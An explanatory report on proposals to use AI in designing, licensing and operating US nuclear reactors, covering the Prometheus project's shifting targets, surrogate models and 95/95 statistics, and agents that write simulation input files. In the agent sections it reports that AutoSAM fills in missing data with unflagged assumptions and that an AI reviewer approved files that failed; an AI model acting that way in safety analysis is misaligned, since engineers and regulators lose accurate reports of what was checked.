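# Using AI to design, license and operate nuclear reactors: time savings, human oversight and safety assurance

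## How reactors are designed and licensed, and what AI is promised to change

Nuclear engineers have simulated reactors on computers since the 1950s. Since 2025, the US government, its national laboratories and more than twenty companies have proposed using artificial intelligence (AI) at every stage of a reactor's life, from the first sketch of the core to daily operation. Some of the AI systems are small neural networks that imitate a single physics calculation. Others use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write documents and operate engineering software. People check the results in nearly all the plans, but which results they check, and how closely, varies a good deal.

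The main motive for using AI is speed. John Wagner, who directs Idaho National Laboratory (INL), the centre of US government research on nuclear energy, told a House subcommittee on January 7 that federal policy calls for nuclear capacity to grow from 100 to 400 gigawatts by 2050 (Wagner, 2026, *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*). He said the newest large US reactors, Vogtle Units 3 and 4 in Georgia, took 11 years to build, and cited a government projection of six years for the next plant of the same design.

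In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors. The Department of Energy (DOE) funds reactor research and authorises some test reactors itself.

### From first concept to a running plant

A reactor project begins with a concept that specifies the fuel, the coolant that carries heat out of the core, the power level and a rough layout. The commercial plants now running in the US use ordinary water as coolant. Many newer designs use helium, molten salt or liquid sodium, which the industry has far less experience with.

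Detailed design then fixes the dimensions, materials, pipework and control systems. Engineers rely on simulation codes, large programs that each solve the equations for one part of the physics, such as how neutrons sustain the chain reaction, how heat passes from fuel to coolant, or how metal stretches and weakens. A slightly wider fuel rod alters the chain reaction, which alters the heat, which alters the stress in the metal, so several teams may have to rerun their work after a single change.

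A developer who wants to use a new alloy or fuel has to qualify it, which means showing by experiment that it survives heat and radiation for as long as the design assumes. Wagner (2026), in a second *Testimony of Dr. John C. Wagner*, told a Senate committee in March that qualifying materials has historically taken 10 to 20 years and often limits advanced reactors more than their design does.

For the safety analysis, engineers list events that could damage the plant, such as a broken pipe, a failed pump or the loss of outside electricity. They simulate each event, often many times under different assumptions, and compare the results with limits the regulator accepts. They also estimate the probability of various combinations of failures.

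All this goes into the safety analysis report, in which an applicant shows that the reactor meets the safety requirements. A developer can submit a preliminary report for a construction permit and then a final report for an operating licence, or apply once for a combined licence. The reports are slow and expensive to produce because writers must compile safety data and language from many sources, according to Power Magazine's *INL Enlists NVIDIA on ‘PROMETHEUS’ AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines*.

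NRC staff then review the application. They check the report against the regulations, run some of their own calculations and send the applicant requests for additional information (RAIs), which are formal written questions that the applicant must answer. For example, staff might ask why a heat transfer formula still holds in a coolant channel narrower than any in the experiments it is based on. A good answer may take a paragraph or months of new analysis. The staff then set out their conclusions in a safety evaluation. Congress and the White House have separately pressed the NRC to finish certain reviews within 18 months, a change unrelated to AI.

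Construction includes work in factories as well as on the site. Wagner told the House that the heavy steel forgings for a reactor pressure vessel can take three to five years from order to delivery, so developers try to order them well in advance. During construction, inspectors check that the plant matches the approved design.

In commissioning, the owner tests the systems, loads fuel and brings the reactor to criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Power then rises in steps, with tests at each step, so a first criticality can come well before a plant can generate electricity. Antares Nuclear brought its Mark-0 design to "zero-power" criticality at Idaho National Laboratory in 2026 under a U.S. Department of Energy pilot programme, according to the department's *Department of Energy Celebrates First Advanced Reactor Criticality*.

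A reactor operates for far longer than it takes to design, license and build. Wagner expects reactors built now to run for 80 years or more. During that time, operators control the plant, technicians test and repair it, and engineers assess each proposed modification against the original safety analysis.

### Who answers for safety, and what they must show

In the US, the company that holds the licence is responsible for the safety of its plant. The NRC sets the requirements, inspects and can order a shutdown, but its approval doesn't relieve the licensee of that responsibility. The federal rules on quality assurance (the required controls on design, software, testing and records) let an applicant give work to contractors, but the applicant remains responsible for the programme. Other rules require the information in an application to be complete and accurate in all material respects. If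 an AI system puts a wrong number into a safety analysis report, the applicant is legally responsible for the error, just as it would be for a consultant's error.

Two ideas shape what the applicant has to show. The first is safety margin, the distance between a calculated value and the value at which analysts assume that harm begins. For example, NRC rules have long limited the temperature of the cladding, the metal tube that encloses the fuel in a water-cooled reactor, to 2,200°F (about 1,204°C) in an accident that drains the coolant. If a simulation gives a peak of 1,050°C, the margin is about 154 degrees. If that simulation could be wrong by 100 degrees, the applicant can count on only about 54. A fast calculation with an unknown error is therefore of little use in a licence application, even if it appears accurate on average.

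Defence in depth means placing several independent protections between the radioactive material and the public, so that no single failure causes a release. In a typical water-cooled plant, the ceramic fuel pellet holds most of the radioactive material, cladding encloses the pellet, a steel vessel and its pipes enclose the cladding, and a containment building encloses them all. Emergency cooling protects these barriers, and evacuation plans protect the public if the barriers still fail. The protections must be independent because a shared weakness can disable several at once. For example, two pumps that share a power cable can stop together, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Similarly, a design calculation and the check on it can both be wrong if they come from the same faulty model.

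### Three kinds of AI tool

A surrogate model is an approximation, often a neural network, that engineers train to reproduce the results of a slow physics simulation. It can return an answer in a fraction of the time, so a team can examine thousands of designs or accident conditions instead of a few dozen.

In an agentic workflow, AI models plan and carry out several steps of a task, calling simulation codes and other tools. For example, if an engineer asked for the peak fuel temperature of a proposed core, the system would prepare the input files, run the codes in order and write up the result.

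A digital twin is a computer model of a particular plant, kept up to date with measurements from that plant. Announcements often use the term more loosely for any detailed virtual replica, including one of an unbuilt reactor.

### The promises of 2026

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. It is a DOE programme to connect the national laboratories' supercomputers, experiments and data with AI, and it aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. Most of the figures now cited come from its nuclear part, and they have changed over the year.

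In his House testimony in January, Wagner called Prometheus "America's nuclear moonshot". He described it as the first demonstration of an autonomous reactor, which AI systems would design, analyse, manufacture and operate "with minimal human intervention". The promised gains were "up to fivefold schedule acceleration" and savings of several billion dollars. Elsewhere in the testimony he was more cautious, saying that AI would augment human judgment in reactor operations and that licensed operators and engineering staff would keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

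DOE published a different pair of numbers when it released 26 Genesis Mission challenges, on February 12 according to Power Magazine. The nuclear entry in the U.S. Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* promises "at least 2x schedule acceleration and greater than 50% operational cost reductions". AI would help to design, license, manufacture, construct and operate reactors "with human-in-the-loop workflows". Idaho National Laboratory (2026) repeated that wording five days later when it announced a partnership with the chip company NVIDIA. In March, however, Wagner repeated the older description to the Senate committee, including the fivefold figure and minimal human intervention.

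By November 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy had a third version of the targets on its web page for the challenges, where "super intelligence" had replaced "artificial intelligence". The department now aims to make design and licensing workflows ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. These gains would lay the foundation for the industry to halve both deployment time and operating costs.

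These figures measure different things, so they don't show a single forecast rising from two to five to ten. Wagner used "up to fivefold", a maximum, for a demonstration of a complete AI-driven process. "At least 2x" is a minimum and refers to the schedule for deploying reactors. The tenfold target applies only to the workflows within design and licensing, and halving deployment time is now a goal for industry to achieve by building on DOE's work.

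A hypothetical project shows how much these differ. Suppose a project takes ten years, including three for design and licensing. Accelerating the whole project fivefold would cut it to two years, and accelerating it twofold would cut it to five. If only design and licensing went ten times faster, it would still take 7.3 years. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and construction, and DOE's page has no separate target for on-site construction.

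Argonne National Laboratory, one of the partners in Prometheus, describes the project's goals differently from DOE. Argonne says the project aims to cut design and licensing timelines by ten times, whereas DOE refers to workflows. A licensing timeline includes the months the regulator spends reading the application, which faster drafting by the applicant doesn't shorten. Argonne also gives a 50% cut in operating staff, whereas DOE gives a 50% cut in operating costs. Those costs also include fuel, parts and outside services, so halving the staff would not by itself halve them.

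The statements differ just as much on what people would do. With a human in the loop, an action can't take effect until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. "Minimal human intervention" suggests the second arrangement or something looser. Argonne's plan for plant operation is somewhere in between, since AI agents would manage routine tasks and alert the operators to complex decisions. The agent would have to recognise which decisions are complex, and that may be the hardest part of the job. The savings are also in some tension with the safeguards, because a plant that halves its staff but still requires a person to approve every AI action has fewer people to do the approving. Meeting a staffing target doesn't show that they could do it well.

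### Prometheus

The Prometheus project is supposed to deliver most of this. It began in November 2025 as a small seed project to test whether the idea was feasible. On July 22, 2026, DOE selected it for a larger award of $60 million over three years, which depends on Congress appropriating the money each year. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) announced the award and reported 32 partners.

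The sum is unusually large for the programme. The American Nuclear Society's *DOE announces Genesis Mission request for applications* had reported a range of $6 million to $15 million for awards of this type. World Nuclear News' *Prometheus project selected for federal support* (2026) reported that this award was the largest single investment among the 278 projects DOE selected, and that DOE and the winners still had to negotiate before any funding was issued.

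INL leads the project with three other national laboratories (Argonne, Oak Ridge and Sandia) and four universities. Industrial partners include reactor developers X-energy, TerraPower, Oklo and Westinghouse, and technology companies NVIDIA, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. According to the project's own page, Idaho National Laboratory's *Prometheus*, companies have committed more than $200 million in cash, staff and other in-kind support, computers, software and data. That total includes a little over $30 million in cash for laboratory and university research, although announcements usually list the two figures separately, as cost share and capital.

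Companies that contribute at least $10 million in cash and in kind hold a seat on the board of the industrial consortium, which shapes the platform's priorities. Nuclear Engineering International reports that X-energy has committed $10 million and offered its Xe-100 reactor and its fuel design as the main technical platform. This gives the researchers a real design to work on, but early results may apply more to one gas-cooled reactor than to reactors in general.

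The partners are mostly building software. Wagner's testimony described Prometheus as a reactor, but Idaho National Laboratory now describes it as a platform that companies will rent through the cloud or run on their own computers. The work has five parts: the platform itself, design and licensing, manufacturing and construction, autonomous operations, and the preparation of old nuclear data for AI. A "digital thread", a continuous record linking the stages, is meant to carry each design change into the analyses, licensing claims and construction plans that depend on it. If it works, it would address the problem in the example of the wider fuel rod, where one team's change leaves another team's calculation out of date.

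Argonne National Laboratory describes four kinds of AI agent that would use this record. Engineering agents would pass design changes between disciplines. Licensing agents would use past regulatory decisions to review new designs during development. Monitoring agents would track manufacturing and construction, and operations agents would handle the routine plant tasks described above.

The results so far come largely from the seed project. *Overview of NE Focus Areas in DOE's Genesis AI Initiative* (Vilim, 2026), a set of slides from Argonne, reported in May that the team had run an end-to-end plant workflow in about 24 hours, compared with two weeks for the manual process. In a second test, a non-expert designed a component and prepared it for simulation at roughly an expert's speed. These are large gains on particular tasks, but the slides don't include error rates or the time an expert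 would need to check the output, so it isn't clear from them how much time a licence applicant would save.

Argonne's list of milestones goes further, with the first digital twin of an operating reactor, AI control of a simulated small reactor, engineering analysis in hours instead of days, and AI-designed hardware installed in an active test reactor. At least the digital twin did not come from the new award, since Wagner had already told the House in January about a first reactor digital twin, which INL made with Idaho State University.

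Since July the project has announced more plans than results. As of October 2026, Idaho National Laboratory listed a prototype platform that the team had built and validated with the seed money, and a March 2027 target for first deploying a production version. The lab also promised to record a baseline before each AI-assisted workflow begins, measure every claimed advantage against that baseline, and publish the benchmarks and data at each major milestone so that outsiders can repeat the tests.

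## Replacing slow simulations with surrogate models

Engineers who use a surrogate model still run the physics code a limited number of times and train the surrogate on the results. They then use the surrogate for most of the remaining cases, and the main difficulty is establishing how large its errors can be.

### Building and testing a surrogate

Building a surrogate model starts with choosing an output and the limit that applies to it. If a water-cooled reactor loses its coolant, for example, the output might be the peak cladding temperature, and the limit 1,204°C. The choice matters because a surrogate can be accurate for most of an accident and still get the peak wrong.

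Engineers then list the uncertain inputs, such as the size of the break or the delay before a pump starts, and give each a range or a probability distribution. They pick combinations of input values to simulate. For training, combinations spread evenly over the ranges usually work better than random ones, which leave clusters and gaps. *A differentiable PCA–GPR surrogate framework for full-transient Bayesian inverse uncertainty quantification* (Yao, Yee and Lien, 2026) used 800 simulations of an Italian test loop in which a molten lead-bismuth mixture circulates without pumps, each with different values of four uncertain inputs.

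Running the physics code takes most of the computing time. Each simulation of the loop took 6 to 15 minutes, so running 800 one after another would take 80 to 200 hours.

The team trained its surrogate on 720 of the runs and held back the other 80 for testing. The test set should consist of complete simulations, because two neighbouring moments of the same accident are almost identical. A surrogate trained on one will easily predict the other, and its measured accuracy will be too high.

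The test also has to match the intended use. *Enhancing Resolution and Reliability with Attention Mechanisms in Nuclear Accident Surrogate Modeling* (Jeong, Khanal and colleagues, 2026) describes a surrogate of MAAP, a code that simulates accidents severe enough to damage the core. The surrogate predicts ten pressures, temperatures and water levels one step ahead, then starts the next step from its own prediction, until it has covered 72 hours. With 15-minute steps, the average error over a whole accident was 8.7 times the error on a single step, so testing only single steps would have missed most of the error.

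Engineers use the held-out runs to work out how the surrogate's errors are distributed. The worst underpredictions, where the surrogate gives a lower temperature than the physics code, matter more than the average error because they make the safety margin look larger than it is. Engineers also record the range of inputs the tests cover and rule out use beyond it. If they later retrain the surrogate on plant data, as some digital twins would require, they need to repeat the tests.

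Finally, they go back to the full physics code for the cases that decide whether the design is safe. These include the hottest cases, those near the edge of the tested range, and the worst accidents for the final design.

### Choosing the type of model

A neural network passes the inputs through layers of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in those calculations until the network's outputs match those of the physics code. Neural networks handle large datasets and many inputs well. But they often need a lot of runs of the physics code for training, and an ordinary network does not indicate when its answer is unreliable.

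A Gaussian process predicts a new case from the training runs, relying mostly on those with similar inputs. It also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction, which grows as the new case moves away from the training data. It works well when there are few inputs and each run takes a lot of computing time. The standard method gets slow with large datasets, because doubling the number of runs makes training take about eight times as long. The uncertainty estimate also depends on an assumption about how smoothly the output varies, so it can be too narrow where the output changes abruptly, such as when a valve opens and the pressure suddenly drops.

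Yao and colleagues chose Gaussian processes for their surrogate model. Each of their simulations produced 10,000 numbers (five measurements at each of 2,000 moments), too many to model separately. They found that five combinations of those numbers captured more than 99% of the variation, so they fitted one Gaussian process to each combination and reconstructed the full history from the five predictions.

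A physics-informed model is usually a neural network whose training also penalises answers that violate known equations, such as the conservation of energy. This can make up for a shortage of data, but developers need the equations in a form they can use. Yao and colleagues ruled out this approach because their commercial simulator doesn't expose its internal equations. Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis (2025), in *Enhancing Nuclear Reactor Core Simulation through Data-Based Surrogate Models*, had the equations for the reactor core they studied with the manufacturer Framatome. They built one surrogate from data alone and another that included physics, and cut computing time by a factor of up to 1,000. A physics-informed model still needs held-out tests, because training discourages violations of the equations but doesn't prevent them.

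### What recent surrogates achieve

The lead-bismuth surrogate's average error on 80 held-out runs was below about 2% of each measurement's range, rising to about 5% on the hardest run. Each evaluation needed roughly 3,000 times less computation than a simulation. The problem was fairly easy, though, because it had four inputs and a large mass of metal that heats and cools slowly.

Severe accidents are harder to predict with surrogates. Jeong and colleagues developed a surrogate using 9,900 MAAP simulations of a Korean reactor design in one type of accident, the loss of the water that cools the plant's pumps and other safety equipment. They tested it on another 1,100 simulations and scored the prediction for each accident on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than guessing each measurement's average over the accident. The median score was 0.947, but 3.8% of the predictions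 scored below zero.

The team then added a check that measures how far the predicted conditions lie from the training data and sends distant cases back to MAAP. The check accepted about 37% of cases, and none of those scored below zero. However, 4% to 13% of the accepted cases, depending on the training run, failed a separate test on core exit temperature. In some of these, the predicted peak was off by more than 100 degrees. The surrogate also tended to underestimate values while conditions were getting worse, which is the unsafe direction.

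Jeong and colleagues didn't report a speed-up because they didn't time MAAP. But since 63% of cases went back to MAAP, the speed-up could not exceed a factor of about 1.6, even if the surrogate took no time and the 11,000 runs used to build it were ignored. The surrogate also needs the times at which pumps and valves operate as input, and some of those times came from the MAAP runs it was meant to replace. The team recommends the surrogate for screening scenarios offline and not for establishing safety margins, which seems right on this evidence.

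### The critical heat flux benchmark

The largest public comparison of machine-learning models in this field concerns critical heat flux, the rate of heating at which boiling water abruptly stops cooling a surface effectively. Beyond that point, the cladding heats up quickly and may fail. Critical heat flux sets the thermal design limit in both main types of water-cooled reactor, according to *Aggregation of Published Non-Uniform Axial Power Data* (Iskhakov, 2025).

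Engineers often predict critical heat flux with the 2006 Groeneveld lookup table, which condenses 24,579 measurements made in heated tubes over 60 years. For a benchmark, the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency asked research teams to train models on the same measurements. These models learn from experiments instead of imitating a slow simulation code, so the benchmark tests accuracy, not speed.

Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise*, reported on 48 models from 31 institutions. The organisers withheld 560 measurements from the teams. Where these fell within the range of the training data, the best models' errors were two to three times lower than the lookup table's. The organisers also tested the models on tubes wider than 16 mm, the widest in the training data. Accuracy fell sharply overall, more for neural networks than for models built from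 decision trees, but the best models still beat the table by a factor of up to two. When the organisers varied one input at a time, the models' predictions also differed widely in parts of the training range that had no measurements.

Reactor fuel comes in bundles of rods, and water flows and mixes between the rods in ways it can't in a single tube. *Assessment of Machine Learning–Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) tested six models trained on the tube data against 4,863 measurements from rod bundles. The most accurate model on bundles used a neural network to correct the lookup table. Its median error rose from about 7% on tubes to 15% on bundles, while the table's rose from 12% to 23%. Although more accurate than the table, the model was still off by more than 25% in 29% of cases.

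Accuracy on tubes was a poor guide for choosing a model. The most accurate of the six models on tubes had a median error of 5%, but on bundles its error was 22%, barely better than the lookup table. Unlike the best model overall, it also used the tube's heated length as an input. Heated length helps predict the result in a simple tube, but the relationship may not carry over to a bundle.

Furlong and colleagues also measured how far the bundles lay outside the training data. In 67% of cases, every input fell within its range in the tube data. But only 36% to 49% of cases, depending on the inputs used, fell within the region that the tube measurements jointly enclose. For example, a dataset might include high pressure with low flow and low pressure with high flow, but never high pressure with high flow. Checking each input separately would not flag that last combination.

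### The 59-run bound

Knowing a surrogate's typical error isn't enough for safety analysis. The NRC's rule on cladding temperature, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* (eCFR), requires "a high level of probability" that the results stay within the limits. Analysts usually aim for a "95/95" result, meaning 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible cases fall below a stated value. The rule also requires an acceptable evaluation model, and the NRC decides whether a surrogate could form part of one.

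The hottest of 59 independent random runs gives an upper bound on the temperature in 95% of cases, with 95% confidence. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the temperature that exactly 95% of cases stay below, so the chance that all N runs fall below it is 0.95^N. For 59 runs, the chance that at least one, and therefore the hottest, lands above it is 1 − 0.95^59, or about 0.951.

The calculation is appealing largely because it doesn't depend on the number of uncertain inputs or the shape of the distribution. It uses a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks, which the German nuclear safety institute GRS brought into nuclear engineering in the early 1990s, according to *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017).

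The bound varies a lot from one set of runs to the next. Pál and Makai (2005), in *Statistical considerations on safety analysis*, drew 1,000 samples of 58 values from a distribution whose true 95th percentile was 27.7. The largest value in each sample ranged from 22.6 to 132.3, and it exceeded 27.7 in 949 of the samples, as the formula predicts. An analyst who gets a high result, repeats the 59 runs and reports the lower of the two bounds no longer has 95% confidence in it.

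More runs give a steadier estimate. *Evaluation of Wilks' One-sided Non-parametric Formula Against Analytical Parametric Methods* (Hallee and Metzroth, 2017) found that an estimate from 59 runs tends to be well above the true 95th percentile. It recommended 153 runs, which let the analyst use the fourth-largest result with the same guarantee.

A bound on temperature also doesn't cover the rule's other limits, such as cladding oxidation and hydrogen production. Pál and Makai point out that two outputs can pass when tested separately but fail when tested together. They therefore count a run as a success only if it meets every limit. If all 59 runs succeed, the analyst has 95% confidence that at least 95% of cases meet all the limits.

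### Adding the surrogate's error

Suppose engineers run a surrogate 100,000 times with random inputs and find that its 95th percentile for cladding temperature is 1,130°C. They also run the physics code on 59 held-out cases drawn at random from the same distributions, and find that the surrogate's worst underprediction is 45°C. Adding the two gives 1,175°C, which is 29 degrees below the limit of 1,204°C.

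The 1,175°C figure can be shown to cover only about 90% of cases with 95% confidence, which falls short of a 95/95 bound. The physics code can give more than 1,175°C only if the surrogate gives more than 1,130°C or underpredicts by more than 45°C. The surrogate gives more than 1,130°C in 5% of cases, and the 59 held-out runs show, with 95% confidence, that it underpredicts by more than 45°C in at most 5%. If those two sets of cases don't overlap, up to 10% of cases could exceed 1,175°C. The test also doesn't show how hot those cases get, so some could exceed the limit itself.

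The engineers could recover 95% coverage by allowing 2.5% for each risk. They would use the surrogate's 97.5th percentile and the worst underprediction in 119 held-out runs, since 1 − 0.975^119 is also 0.951. For one fixed design, however, it is simpler to get the bound without the surrogate. The 59 held-out runs are random runs of the full physics code, so the hottest of them is already a 95/95 bound.

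The 1,175°C figure also refers to what the physics code would calculate, not necessarily what would happen in a reactor, so it doesn't account for any error in the code itself. The NRC's rule treats a change or error as significant if it moves the calculated peak temperature by more than 50°F (28°C), and companies must report it within 30 days. The remaining margin in the example is about equal to that threshold.

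### When the training runs pay for themselves

If the physics code takes 10 hours a run, a 59-run analysis takes 590 hours of computing. Running the code 500 times to train a surrogate takes 5,000 hours, so building one for a single analysis would be wasteful.

Evaluating 10,000 designs with the physics code would take 100,000 hours. A surrogate trained in 5,000 hours would cut that by a factor of 20. Adding 59 runs to test the surrogate and another 59 to analyse the chosen design brings the total to 6,180 hours and reduces the saving to a factor of about 16. The surrogate would need the design's dimensions as inputs as well as the accident conditions, and the 500 training runs may not be enough to cover them all.

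These hours are total computing time, which can be longer than the time a team waits for results. A team with 59 machines can finish 59 independent runs in 10 hours, so a surrogate may save little calendar time on a standard safety analysis. Surrogates save more time when each new design depends on the results of the last one, because the team can't run all the simulations at once.

### How surrogates fail

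Extrapolation is the best-documented failure. Warning signs are that a new case lies far from the training data or that models trained on the same data give different answers, but these signs aren't dependable. The distance check that Jeong and colleagues used was good at identifying accidents with very poor overall scores, but hardly better than chance at identifying errors in core-exit temperature. A surrogate can also predict conditions that look ordinary but are wrong.

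Rare accidents may be missing from the training data. If a certain sequence of failures occurs in 1% of cases, 59 random runs have a 55% chance of including no example of it. The held-out test then gives a good result because it doesn't include the difficult case. When the test does include a few such cases, they pull the average score well below the median. In one version of the MAAP surrogate, the median score was 0.938 and the average was 0.836.

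Crashed simulations can leave similar gaps. In the rod-bundle study, 72 of 4,935 simulations failed to reach a solution. About 85% of these failures came at low coolant flow, where roughly a quarter of the runs failed. A surrogate trained only on the runs that finish will have the least data where the physics is most difficult. Dropping crashed runs also undermines the 59-run bound, since the remaining runs are no longer a random sample. GRS (2025) has added guidance on crashed runs to the validation manual for its accident code, ATHLET.

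An optimiser can select a design because the surrogate's errors make it look better than it is. Suppose 10,000 designs would all reach 1,150°C in the physics code, and the surrogate's errors are random and independent, with a standard deviation of 15°C. The surrogate will typically predict about 1,092°C for the design that looks coolest, and the optimiser will pick it, although it is no better than the others. Errors for similar designs are usually related, so the bias would probably be smaller in practice, but in the same direction.

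Some optimisers are especially efficient because a neural network can show how its output would respond to a small change in each input. *Gradient-based optimization of nuclear criticality experiments using neural surrogate eigenvalue sensitivities* (2026) describes such a surrogate, whose input is the material in each cell of an experiment. This efficiency could also lead an optimiser to the surrogate's errors sooner. Engineers can spot this if the physics code keeps giving worse results than the surrogate for the winning designs. They can add those runs to the training data and search again, but they still need new full runs for the final choice. The 45-degree allowance in the earlier example came from random cases, so it wouldn't apply to a design that an optimiser had selected.

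Errors inherited from the physics code are the hardest to notice because the held-out tests compare the surrogate with that same code, so a surrogate could match the code perfectly and still be wrong about the reactor. Furlong and colleagues varied only one uncertain setting in a reference bundle, the coefficient for turbulent mixing between channels, and found that the calculated margin to critical heat flux changed by more than 45%. A surrogate trained with any one of those values would have reproduced whatever error that value caused.

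Only experiments or a separate code that doesn't share the same assumptions can reveal this kind of error. Jeong and colleagues trained and tested their accident surrogate entirely on MAAP output, without comparing it with plant data, experiments or MELCOR, the other widely used severe-accident code.

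## Using AI agents to run design and safety calculations

Every run of a physics code starts from an input file that describes the reactor's geometry, materials and starting conditions. Analysts usually write this file by hand from reports, drawings and spreadsheets, which can take days to weeks for a complex system, according to *AutoSAM* (Abulawi, Ndum and colleagues, 2026). AI agents can now write many of these files in minutes. Confirming that a file describes the reactor correctly is harder, because a physics code will often run an incorrect description without warning.

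### One task from request to result

*MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent for MOOSE, Idaho National Laboratory's framework for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. In one demonstration, the agent modelled a hexagonal steel duct of the kind that holds fuel in a sodium-cooled reactor. When one side of the duct gets hotter than the other, that side expands more and the duct bends, which moves the fuel and alters the chain reaction.

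The plain-English request gave the material properties, the mesh (the grid of cells on which the code solves its equations) and the boundary conditions (what happens at the edges of the model). The agent searched MOOSE's examples, opened a similar input file and looked up the components it needed. In a real project, it would also retrieve the plant's design documents. An engineer could check the collected values and their sources before the agent writes anything.

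The agent wrote the input file and ran it through deterministic checks, which are ordinary programs that apply fixed rules to look for unbalanced brackets, unknown parameter names and references to surfaces that don't exist. MOOSE also tries to load the file. The checks found three errors, including solver settings that MOOSE doesn't support, and the agent edited the file until it passed. The whole process took 25 tool calls and 85.6 seconds.

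The resulting simulation produced the same bent shape as the published model. However, Li and colleagues let the agent read a published reference input, so the case doesn't show that the agent could have built the model alone.

A second person could approve the input file before a long series of runs, and an engineer should review the processed output before anyone uses it in a design. MOOSEnger records each check result with the exact version of the file that was checked. If the agent changes even one number, the new version has to pass the checks again. The language model can propose changes, but separate software accepts or rejects the file.

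*Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (Abulawi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a new memory that carries lessons and successful repairs from one of the assistant's sessions to the next. The memory uses validation results to exclude failed repairs. But it could still store a repair that makes a file run with the wrong physics, and the agent might then repeat that repair in later projects.

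### How often the agent succeeds

Li and colleagues tested MOOSEnger on 200 requests for files covering heat conduction, fluid flow, reactor meshes and other problems. With GPT-5.2 as the language model, 179 of the files ran to completion, compared with 10 when GPT-5.2 wrote each file in one attempt without the agent's documentation and tools. With Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model that a company can run on its own computers, the number of files that ran to completion rose from 0 to 153. Reactor developers may need a model they can run themselves because export controls can rule out sending design data to an outside service.

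A file counted as a success if the simulation finished without an error code. To test the physics as well, the team gave the agent ten problems with known solutions. For each one, they chose a solution, such as a temperature field, and then worked out which heat source would produce it. The agent had to build a simulation that reproduced the field from the equations and the source.

With Gemma, eight of the ten simulations ran and met the error limit. The limit was loose. In the simplest problem, it was 20% of the typical size of the field, but the actual error was about 0.03%.

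A second language model judged whether each file matched the request and approved all ten, including the two that failed to run. In one of these, the agent had included the required constraint on the average value but configured it incorrectly. An AI reviewer can evidently approve a file that contains the right item even when that item doesn't work.

### AutoSAM

AutoSAM works from less orderly materials to write input files for SAM, an Argonne code that simulates the flow of coolant and heat through a whole reactor system. SAM is closed-source, so language models' training data probably contains little of it.

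The system uses one language-model agent with instructions on SAM's file format, a searchable copy of SAM's manuals and seven tools. The tools read spreadsheets and text, extract information from PDFs and images, run Python, and help the agent create and check the input file. The agent first records what it finds in the PDFs and images, with sources, in a readable intermediate file. An engineer can correct this file before the agent converts it to SAM's format.

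Abulawi and colleagues tested AutoSAM on four cases. The first was sodium flowing through an insulated one-metre pipe. The outlet temperature matched the inlet temperature, as it should, but this is a weak test because the two would also match if the agent had entered the wrong pipe length or heat capacity. The second was a fuel channel in which the incoming coolant warmed by 100 degrees over ten seconds. The fuel warmed too, and the chain reaction weakened as expected.

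In the third case, the agent had to combine a drawing and a PDF to model the core of the Advanced Burner Test Reactor, a sodium-cooled design, as five parallel channels. The fourth case was the main coolant loop of the Molten Salt Reactor Experiment, for which the user had to supply component dimensions and pump data that were missing or unclear in the documents.

All four models ran and showed the expected trends. The agent used all 79 values from the spreadsheets in the first two cases. In the other two, it recovered 45 of 51 expected items from PDFs and all 37 from images, some of them by inference. The team did not compare the models with ones built by human analysts or report a comparison with measurements from the molten salt reactor, which operated in the 1960s.

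The simulations ran despite the six missing items, which is concerning. AutoSAM's file-writing tool includes an instruction to fill in whatever is missing, following good engineering practice. The agent labels these values as assumptions, but only when it has recognised that something was missing. In the third case, a user noticed that the pressure was too high, and the agent traced this to an incorrect pressure-loss value. A person also had to run SAM and report its errors to the agent, so this version automated writing the file but not the full cycle of running and repairing it.

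### Agents that build data-driven models

Agents can also build the fast models that engineers use alongside physics codes. In *Automating Data-Driven Modeling and Analysis for Engineering Applications*, Liu, Abulawi and colleagues (2025) gave agents the critical heat flux measurements from the benchmark in the previous section. The agents had to train a group of neural networks whose disagreement would help indicate the uncertainty of each prediction.

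The team compared a single agent with a group in which a supervisor passed work to agents that wrote and debugged code. Each system made ten attempts, and all 20 attempts produced a working model. The human-built model came from a systematic search over network designs.

| Typical test error (kW/m²) | Best of ten | Average | Worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of agents | 230.2 | 250.4 | 301.9 |
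| Single agent | 234.4 | 251.1 | 293.4 |
| Human-built model | 228.9 (one model) | – | – |

Liu and colleagues concluded that the agents performed on par with human experts, but based this on the best of ten attempts. The average attempt's error was 9% to 10% higher than the human-built model's, and the worst attempt's was 32% higher. The best attempts were also picked by their error on the test data, so they look somewhat better than they would on new data. The human-built model also combined the best networks from several searches, but the researchers ran those searches on separate validation data.

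The labour saved may still be worth a small loss of accuracy, although the team did not report how many hours people spent on either approach. The agents also needed careful instructions and occasional hints. They ran on GPT-4.1 and o3, both from early 2025, so newer models would probably do better.

### Oklo and the Pluto reactor

Oklo, one of the Prometheus partners, plans to use similar agents in the conceptual design of Pluto, a fast test reactor in DOE's pilot programme. Dalton (2026), in *Oklo And INL Team Up On Using AI*, reported in May that the company would connect Prometheus to its own design and analysis software and use the combined system for modelling, simulation and technical documents.

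The announcement described plans and reported no completed calculations, measured time savings or error rates. Idaho National Laboratory's production version of Prometheus is still to come, so Oklo's early work presumably relies on the prototype.

Conceptual design also requires more of an agent than writing an input file for a reactor that someone else has specified. *PhysDesignBench* (2026) tested agents on 26 physics-based engineering tasks from outside the nuclear industry. The agents had to produce working designs with limited time and simulation runs, and the best of 11 combinations of model and agent passed five tasks.

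Pluto's fuel will contain plutonium, which makes it risky to adapt an input file from a uranium-fuelled reactor. A small share of the neutrons from fission emerge late, and their delay makes the chain reaction slow enough to control. The share is about 0.65% for uranium-235 but only about 0.2% for plutonium-239. If an agent kept the uranium value, the simulated reactor would look easier to control than the real one.

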